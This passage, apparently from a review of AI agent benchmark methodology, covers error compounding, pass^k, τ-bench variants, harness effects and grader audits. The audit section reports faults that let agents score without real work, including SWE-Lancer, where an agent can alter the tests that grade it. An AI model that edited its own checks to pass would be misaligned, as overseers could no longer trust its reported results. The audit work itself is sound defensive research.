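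Ord had not formally compared the exponential curve with alternatives. He stopped assuming a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The Weibull gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every agent, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people.

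The change matters most for very short and very long tasks. For a hypothetical agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, the two curves give:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

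METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, it also gives a limit about 20 times higher than the Weibull does for the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. A business that needs that reliability therefore can't infer the limit from an agent's 50% time horizon.

It is also doubtful that the hazard falls during a task at all. In the example with easy and hard jobs, the agent fails 5% of jobs at the first step. By the 20th step, it has failed most of the hard jobs, so only 1.2% of the surviving runs fail there. The failure rate seems to fall even though the agent never gets better at either kind of job. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks differ in difficulty, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, a fitted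 k of 0.6 shows only that the k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs give more information, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao compared single-run success in METR's data with the chance that two runs both succeed (pass^2) and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In one of METR's two data releases, the comparison suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. The other release also showed signs of a rising hazard, but they disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

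Even this method assumes that the first 20 minutes of a long task are as hard as a 20-minute task, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a chain of 48. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on the first model and about half on the second. So a step can become harder merely because it belongs to a longer task, and a step score from a short test will then be too high for the longer task.

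Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint. The error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that splitting a long job into parts can help, provided something checks each part's result before the next part uses it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues investigated why accuracy drops over a long job. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

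Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect at turn 100, but smaller models still got worse, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, including in the large models. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. For such a model, pⁿ is too high because p falls after the first error.

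Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

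If every step were equally hard, GPT-5 would need 99.99% accuracy per step to complete as many steps as it does, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would need 99.81%. A test of single additions could hardly distinguish the two models, although GPT-5 completes 18 times as many steps. But addition is a narrow task with one right plan, and a model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

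Tool calls offer a more realistic way to estimate r, the share of errors that agents repair. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran seven models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, with and without a deliberate error. To create the error, the software changed one input of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then saw the result and could correct the call. A program checked the calls, the final records and the values in the answer.

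Across 1,085 pairs of runs, altering the input raised the failure rate from 52% to 75%. Many runs failed even without the change, often because the agent never made a working call. In the 376 pairs where the altered call and all later ones ran without a formal error, the failure rate rose from 26% to 71%. Agents solved 277 of these tasks in the normal run but failed 186 of them after the change, so the repair rate r is about one third. With that repair rate and 95% step accuracy, an agent would finish 51% of 20-step tasks.

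This value for r is only rough. The agents' own tool calls were correct, so the only sign of trouble was a result for the wrong city or patient, which is harder to notice than an error message. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, were also old, and their instructions did not list the inputs that each tool required. An earlier version of the paper put the probability that an error spreads at about 0.62, but Gurram has since withdrawn that figure because the old scoring did not measure spread.

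The effect was barely visible when three language models judged the same pairs by majority vote, with the failure rate rising by only 2.5 points. The models compared each answer with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which did not contain the correct temperature.

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in the METR data that Zhao reanalysed date from 2025, as does GPT-5. Self-conditioning probably matters less now that reasoning is standard. But Zhao's two models reasoned before answering, and their accuracy on the early steps still fell when the chain grew longer. It is unsafe to assume that steps have become independent, or that newer agents repair only a third of their errors.

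### What a score measures

So far the problem has been to predict whether an agent finishes a known task, but a buyer usually wants to know about an ability, such as handling office work without help. Nobody can observe such an ability directly. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with traits such as personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct, the trait or ability behind a test, gets its meaning from its relations to other things. They called these relations a nomological network. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores relate to other measures as the network predicts.

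Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends this approach for language models. A rival approach, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability exists and causes the scores, which is hard to establish for a language model. Under Messick and Kane's approach, researchers judge whether evidence supports a particular use of a score, but Freiesleben argues that this gives little help in defining the ability.

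A network might predict that an office-work agent's score rises with scores on other tests of multi-step work, depends less on general knowledge, and tracks how much of the agent's work an employer accepts. The first prediction concerns convergent validity, which means that tests of the same ability agree. The second concerns discriminant validity, which means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes to measure both with a latent factor model, which treats each score as a mixture of a shared ability and influences specific to that test. If a tool-use benchmark correlates as closely with a trivia quiz as with other tool-use benchmarks, it may be measuring a model's general ability.

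Freiesleben would start from established theories of human ability and revise them as evidence comes in. He acknowledges the objection that abilities may fit together differently in a language model. We would expect a person who can add two numbers almost perfectly to keep a running total for 15 turns, but many of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested could not. However, it is much easier to give hundreds of tests to one model than to one person, so researchers can check a large network. They would still need results from real work to learn how high the success rate is, since correlations show only whether scores move together.

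In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues use construct validity to criticise benchmarks that AI researchers treat as measures of general ability. They argue that a limited collection of tasks can't represent ability in general.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how often benchmark designers deal with such problems. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks that met the study's criteria, taken from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, although almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world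 tasks.

These figures measure how often the evidence is missing, not how wrong the scores are. Some of the faults that Bean and colleagues describe raise scores, and others lower them. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so scores on them overstate how well a model would handle awkward ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks demand answers in a particular format, which can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

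### Attempts to calculate the gap

*Measurement Without Validity* tries to combine the weaknesses of an evaluation into one number. It assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of three layers and proposes that total validity is at most their product, V₁ × V₂ × V₃:

- **V₁, the tasks:** how closely the mix of test tasks matches the ideal mix for the ability.
- **V₂, the simulation:** how well results with simulated users agree with results with real ones.
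- **V₃, the judgment:** how well the grader agrees with an independent standard.

If the layers lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The paper presents the formula as a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Like pⁿ, it assumes independence, and the paper warns that the true value may be lower if models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the answers.

The paper gives no total for any of the benchmark configurations it examined, because V₃ was missing each time. Three of the four benchmarks grade with a single fixed rule, so there is no second rater to measure agreement with. The fourth relies partly on a language model, but nobody had published a comparison of its grades with human ones. Experts could fill this gap by grading a sample of the same runs.

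Even a complete product would not show how far to lower a score, because errors in a layer can make the score too high or too low. The paper cites a study in which agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real ones on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult tasks.

Theory sets only wide limits even on the simplest part of the gap, the one between single-step scores and finished jobs. As with TaskBench's averages, much depends on how the errors are spread. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and never repairs its mistakes could finish anywhere from none to 95% of its 20-step jobs. Finding where a particular agent falls in that range for a particular kind of job requires running it on whole jobs and checking the results.

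## Experiments that repeat, widen or alter a test

Researchers test how much a score depends on the particular benchmark by rerunning the same tasks, adding new ones, or changing the software around the model. Many of these experiments start from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark that is the standard example of a test in which the agent's tools actually run.

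### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

In τ-bench the agent works for an online shop or an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can read or change it only through a set of tools. The agent must also follow a policy document, which, for example, lets it exchange an order only after delivery. A second language model (originally GPT-4) plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has to get the details from the customer, check them against the policy and make the right changes within 30 messages and tool calls.

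One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The grader computes r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. It sets r_action to 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It sets r_output to 1 if the agent's messages contain the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64".

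This comparison is fair only if each task has one correct ending, so Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved. The grader can still accept a run that breaks the policy. If the agent returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, for example, the database still ends up correct. Flaws in the customer's instructions can also make good runs fail. Of 40 failed GPT-4o runs that the researchers read, four came from typos or ambiguities in those instructions.

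An agent can pass a task without using the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, probably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. On airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are more arbitrary, it fell from 33% to 11%. The two sets of tasks seem to test rather different abilities, and this difference is lost when their scores are averaged.

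The customers in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for a mobile phone company, where the customer also has tools. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. A program combined small faults into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Each fault has a function that causes it, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. The program also confirmed that each task stays unsolved until every repair is complete.

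Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of these phone tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 34%. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent controlled all the tools than when it had to guide a customer. A test with no customer would therefore overstate how well the agent could run a support desk.

Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the retail customer had an error rate of 40% and a critical error rate of 12%. The rates were 16% and 6% for the phone customer, whose tools limit what it can do. A critical error can make a capable agent fail, so these mistakes probably lower scores somewhat.

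The tasks in both benchmarks are short. According to a comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the average reference solution uses about three tool calls. An agent may make more while looking things up.

### Running the same task again

A success rate averages over tasks and attempts, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (all k attempts succeed) to complement the older pass@k (at least one does). Suppose a researcher runs each task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The estimates, averaged over tasks, are:

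pass^k = mean of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − mean of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%. Since there are only two failures, every group of four contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

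Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead, which gives 32%, would overstate pass^k on average. With a single run per task, this method would return the ordinary success rate for every k.

Two agents can have the same success rate and very different values of pass^k. Imagine a steady agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, and an erratic agent that has an independent 75% chance on every task:

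| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (pass^1) | 75% | 75% |
| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 75% | 32% |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 75% | 99.6% |

An airline that lets agents act alone would prefer the steady agent, as long as the airline can tell which requests to send to a person. A programmer with reliable automatic tests might prefer the erratic agent, because at least one of a few attempts will almost always work.

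Real agents fall between the two. GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024. Its pass^8 would have been 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had either always passed or always failed each task. It was actually just under 25%, so its failures clustered on hard tasks, but it also failed many tasks that it could sometimes do.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models are more dependable by testing 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which auditors had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times.

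They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails a task, and 0 if it passes half the time. Over many attempts, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.25. The measure is designed to exclude accuracy, so an agent can look more consistent on hard tasks just because it never solves them.

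Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency stayed low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall score, which also covers robustness and how well agents judge their own success, improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. This is good evidence that a rising success rate doesn't bring equal gains in dependability, although it comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one harness.

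Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions between runs. Tool failures and new data formats (such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00") did little harm to most models' performance. Rewording the instructions did more, especially on GAIA, where several models' scores dropped sharply.

The result on tool failures may be too favourable. The test software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see only 2.1% of its calls fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Rewording can also change how hard a task is. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out.

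After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. On the airline tasks, most models' answers distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Even a fairly consistent agent is hard to use safely if neither it nor its owner can predict which requests it will get wrong.

Repeated runs can also show how bad the failures are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs from the same instructions, which came from a 2016 statistics competition. Each program had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets that Codex had no access to.

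Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Eight had errors similar to those of middle-ranking entries in the original competition, and none matched the best human entries. The two worst were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The average error of the 17 programs that ran, about 19 billion standard deviations, describes none of them well.

An analyst would notice an error of that size at once, so the programs with plausible but poor estimates might do more harm in practice. The study covers one model and one task, which is too little for a general comparison with experts, but its results are a good reason to report the spread and size of errors alongside a pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose that benchmarks for agents rerun every task and automatically vary its wording, tools and data.

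### Broader tasks and harder tasks

Repeating a benchmark can't show how an agent would do on requests that the benchmark leaves out. In May 2026, Keren, Calderon and colleagues described in *A Matter of TASTE* a way to generate new tasks for τ²-bench that use its tools in more varied combinations. Designers usually write a customer's story first and then work out which tool calls it needs. Keren and colleagues' three-stage method, TASTE (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution), starts with the tools instead, much as TaskBench's designers did.

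**Sampling sequences.** A simple statistical model picks each tool on the basis of the two before it. Gemini-3-Flash then judges whether a realistic request could lead to the whole sequence. The sampler keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences and chooses the next tool with probability

P(tool | previous two) ∝ (S⁺ / S⁻)^T

where S⁺ and S⁻ measure how often the tool follows that pair in plausible and implausible sequences. The exponent T falls from 3 towards 1 during training, so the sampler follows its counts less rigidly as it goes on. It learns, for example, not to change a reservation after cancelling it. On airline tools, 87% of the trained model's sequences were plausible, compared with 7% when it picked tools at random.

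**Selecting sequences.** The researchers draw 2,000 sequences for each domain, group similar ones and keep the most central sequence in each group. They treat swapping one search tool for another as a small difference and swapping a search for a cancellation as a large one. They keep 50 sequences for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the phone company, matching the number of tasks in the original benchmark.

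**Writing and hardening tasks.** A language model writes a request and matching database records for each sequence. An agent with partial hints has to solve this base task to show that a solution exists. Gemini-3-Pro then makes the task harder without changing the correct tool calls. In one hardened airline task, the customer has two similar New York bookings, tries to pay with a card that isn't on file, and claims a higher membership level than he has.

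The result is a benchmark called τᶜ-Bench, which cost $725 to generate. Keren and colleagues report that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks, in a corrected version, to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. But the 0.28 is a pass^3 score, while the other three figures are ordinary success rates. The like-for-like results are:

| Gemini-3-Flash as the agent | Original tasks | New tasks |
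|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.2 as customer | 82% | 56% |
| Retail, GPT-5.2 as customer | 87% | 55% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.2 as customer | 94% | 61% |
| Airline, Gemini-3-Flash as customer | 72% | 34% |
| Retail, Gemini-3-Flash as customer | 88% | 44% |
| Telecom, Gemini-3-Flash as customer | 90% | 55% |

Scores fell from 82–94% to 55–61% with one simulated customer, and from 72–90% to 34–55% with the other. Gemini-3-Flash also lost more than most agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72% to 64% on airline tasks and from 81% to 72% on telecom tasks.

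These drops combine the effects of at least three changes. The new tasks use more varied combinations of tools, they are longer, and their customers and databases are deliberately confusing. The number of different pairs of consecutive tools in the airline solutions rose from 20 to 133, but the average airline solution also grew from 2.8 calls to 11.4, and longer solutions contain more pairs. Longer solutions also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, even with familiar tools. Within the new benchmark, success was 30% lower on the longer half of the tasks than on the shorter half.

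Keren and colleagues partly isolated the effect of deliberately hardening the tasks by testing two agents on the airline and retail tasks before and after the change. Success rates were 36–55% lower afterwards. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash's total relative decline from the original tasks was 53% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks. Hardening could therefore account for most, and perhaps nearly all, of the reported drop. When GPT-5.2 rewrote the tasks instead of Gemini, success fell by only 16–37%.

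A smaller experiment points the same way. The researchers applied TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, and tested agents on original, base and hardened tasks:

| Agent | Original tasks | Base tasks | Hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
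| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The base tasks were not noticeably harder than the originals for three agents, and were far easier for DeepSeek-3.1. Hardening the tasks then lowered scores by 24 to 34 points. These are single runs, with 50 tasks in each new set and only 24 originals, so small differences mean little.

Variety may still matter. In the customer-service domains, the base tasks come with long, step-by-step requests, and the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could solve with hints. Clear instructions may have offset the extra difficulty of unfamiliar tool combinations. A cleaner experiment would keep the new sequences as short as the originals and make the customers about as vague.

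The new scores also don't estimate success with real customers, because TASTE spreads tasks across the combinations of tools that a language model rates as plausible, not according to how often customers need them. Some of the resulting stories are forced. In one base task, a shopper asks for the list of product categories three times, with the excuse that she accidentally closed it. Some real customers do invent a credit card or a membership level, but a company would want to know how many before using the hardened score to plan staffing.

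TASTE is good at distinguishing strong agents that all score near the top of an older test. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 72% on the original airline tasks, but 64% and 34% respectively on the new ones. The difference seems to reflect the agents rather than broken tasks, because Keren and colleagues read the 15 tasks that no agent solved and found them all valid. Publishing the base and hardened scores side by side would let readers see how much of a drop comes from difficult customers.

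### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer who distrusts the percentages may still trust the ranking of the agents, and the scores that Keren and colleagues report can be used to check whether that ranking holds on new tasks. With Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated customer, Spearman's ρ between the rankings of six agents on the original and new tasks is 0.89 for telecom, but only 0.37 for retail and 0.29 for the airline. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, the ranking of five agents is much more stable, with ρ between 0.82 and 0.97. One or two changes in rank would move these figures a lot with so few agents, but the choice of simulated customer clearly affected which agent looked best.

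Contests with a hidden test set give more direct evidence, because entrants can't tune their agents to tasks they haven't seen. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 149-team contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 for the 13 teams with both scores on the execution track.

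The negative figure is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have been worthless or moderately informative. The planning result is firmer and shows that a ranking can carry over even when the scores do not, since hidden scores on that track averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, which left many ties for the hidden tasks to break.

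Rankings transfer even less reliably between benchmarks. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Some disagreement is appropriate, since tests of coding and customer service shouldn't rank agents identically. Noise also causes some of it. If an agent passes 60% of 50 tasks, its score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so two agents five points apart could easily swap places on a second set of tasks.

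Patel and colleagues propose measuring how well a leaderboard's rankings predict rankings elsewhere, using three increasingly difficult checks. The easiest holds back some of the benchmark's own tasks. The next ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and tests them on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords requests, renames machines or adds irrelevant details. They would count correlations of 0.85 or more on most of these checks as evidence against their worry that rankings don't carry over. The design is sensible, but they have not yet run the full study, so there is little evidence to support it so far.

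### Changing the setup around the model

Moving a model to another harness can change its score by 20 points. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, built a benchmark of long tasks, mostly in software, that take about 90 tool calls per scenario. They ran ten of its 32 scenarios in their own harness and in kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for building agents. Average scores out of 100 were:

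| Model | Benchmark's own harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by nearly seven points in the benchmark's own harness but loses by nearly 18 in Anthropic's. A reader who saw only the standard results would underrate Claude Opus 4.5 for a company that already uses Anthropic's harness. Gemini 3 Pro's scores hardly changed. Ten scenarios are too few to measure each difference precisely, but an effect of 20 points is hard to attribute to chance.

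One likely reason is that developers train models with particular tools and instructions. A model that has learned to edit files in one format may waste calls or corrupt a file when another harness expects a different format, and so fail a task it might otherwise have solved. Elicitation is the effort researchers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, instructions, examples and budget. When elicitation is weak, a test understates what the model can do.

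Changing the setup makes a large difference for the newest models too. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which publishes the test. The standard score therefore understated what the model could do on this test by almost 30 points. But the 100% applies only to the model with the adapted setup, and a company with a new kind of task may not have one.

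Results also depend on budget, and the simplest way to use a larger one is to make more attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, calling a model again after a failed test could match much more elaborate agents at lower cost. This works only where something can check each attempt. For example, a travel agency that can't tell which of four bookings is right couldn't use the erratic agent, despite its pass@4 of 99.6%.

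Using tools more can make a model more accurate in a single attempt. In one experiment that Patel and colleagues summarise, Llama 4 Maverick reached 50–68% accuracy on ten maintenance scenarios when it searched its reference documents once. When it could search repeatedly, it reached about 90%, but it took around two minutes instead of 9 to 20 seconds and used 4.5 to 10 times as much text. Both results describe the model fairly, and which is more relevant depends on how long a user can wait and how much they can spend.

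Extra reasoning has more mixed effects, and doesn't guarantee that a test will show what a model can do. In another of the experiments, extended reasoning raised the clarity scores of a system built on the Gemma 4 model from 61% to 92%, but did not help it retrieve the right data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models in shared software and tracks their costs, reported in 2025 that more reasoning effort did not raise accuracy in most of its comparisons.

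Help from a user can change a score as much as a new harness does. When an AgencyBench agent falls short, a simulated user tells it which requirements it missed and why. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 28% with at most one round of this feedback and 53% with at most two. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 28% to 38%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 9%. Li and colleagues label these figures Pass@1 and Pass@2, although the 1 and 2 count rounds of feedback on one attempt rather than independent attempts.

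The feedback comes directly from the grading criteria, so a real user could match it only by knowing every requirement and checking each one. The higher figures may be reasonable estimates for an agent with a careful supervisor, but they overstate what the agent can finish alone.

An agent's score can depend even on which model plays the customer. Keren and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the original retail tasks when Gemini-3-Flash played the customer and 69% when another copy of GPT-5.2 did. The same switch raised DeepSeek-3.1's score from 47% to 67%. A benchmark that changes its simulated customer between releases can therefore make an agent appear to improve or decline when the agent hasn't changed.

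The right setup depends on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent should test it with the harness, budget and supervision it plans to use. A laboratory checking for dangerous abilities needs the strongest setup it can build, because someone else may build a better one after the model is released. But it should choose that setup using separate practice tasks. Trying many setups on the test itself and reporting the highest score exaggerates ability, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

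## Audits of tasks and graders

Auditors read a benchmark's tasks, grading code and transcripts, and judge for themselves whether the agent completed the task. This can expose wrong verdicts that rerunning the benchmark with the same faulty grader can't. Auditors have typically found faults in a tenth to a third of the tasks or verdicts they examined. Some faults raise scores and others lower them, but many audits look for only one kind.

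### Task validity and outcome validity

The two conditions that auditors check come from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity links having the ability to solving the task, and outcome validity links solving the task to getting a pass. Each link has to hold in both directions, so each can fail in two ways:

| | Score too high | Score too low |
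|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A shortcut lets an agent without the ability solve the task | A fault in the task stops an agent that has the ability |
| Outcome validity | The grader accepts a bad attempt (false pass) | The grader rejects a good attempt (false fail) |

Even a perfect grader would not remove faults in the task itself. In the Lisbon errand, for example, an agent that ignores the dates will still book the right flight if the mock booking site lists only one, and every agent will fail, however capable, if the site has no seats on the requested day.

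### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a 43-item list, published in July 2025. They based it on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, published accounts of faults, and their own experience building tests.

The first part has ten items on task validity. Designers should specify software versions, make sure that outside services stay available, and stop the test if one goes down. They should reset the environment between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze anything that might change, such as a live website. They should also check every task and answer, and ideally write a program that solves each task, to prove it can be solved. If agents fail easy tasks in trial runs, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

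The second part has 20 items on outcome validity, which depend on what the grader examines:

| Grading method | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Comparing text with a key | Accept equivalent wordings, and prevent success by guessing or by listing every possible answer |
| Having a language model judge text | Measure how often the model agrees with people and with itself |
| Running tests on code | Have people check the tests, and vary the inputs enough to reach unusual cases |
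| Comparing the final state of a system | Allow every acceptable end state, and check that nothing else changed |
| Computing a quality score | Choose a measure that an agent can't raise without doing the work |

The third part has 13 items on reporting. Designers should publish the tasks and grading code but hold back a private set, state which ability they are testing, estimate the effect of known flaws, and give margins of error. They should also report scores for people and for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

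When Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten open benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. These counts don't show how far the flaws move a score, so the researchers ran experiments to measure some of the effects:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Inaction counts as success when the agent should refuse a request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
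| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary too little | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and a lenient model as judge | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

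The τ-bench result comes from requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database for these requests is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. The trivial agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate, but the figure applies only to an agent that does nothing. A working agent can pass such a task by refusing for the right reason, or fail it by making a forbidden change. It gets a false pass only if it leaves the database unchanged for the wrong reason, and finding out how often that happened would require reading its transcripts. Similarly, the SWE-Lancer result shows that a perfect score was possible without any work, but it is not evidence that any published score was obtained that way.

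In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%) relied on details of websites that had since changed, so the grader could no longer recognise success. This could have lowered the browser-task score of UI-TARS, then the strongest open-source agent on the benchmark, by at most 28 points, and only if it had completed all 13 tasks correctly.

The checklist also helped the researchers repair a benchmark of their own, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a certain command without checking that the command had run, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

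### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) compared official verdicts with human ones on four tests of tool use. The Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) and τ²-Bench grade mainly by fixed rules. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas use language models as graders, and their tools run on servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

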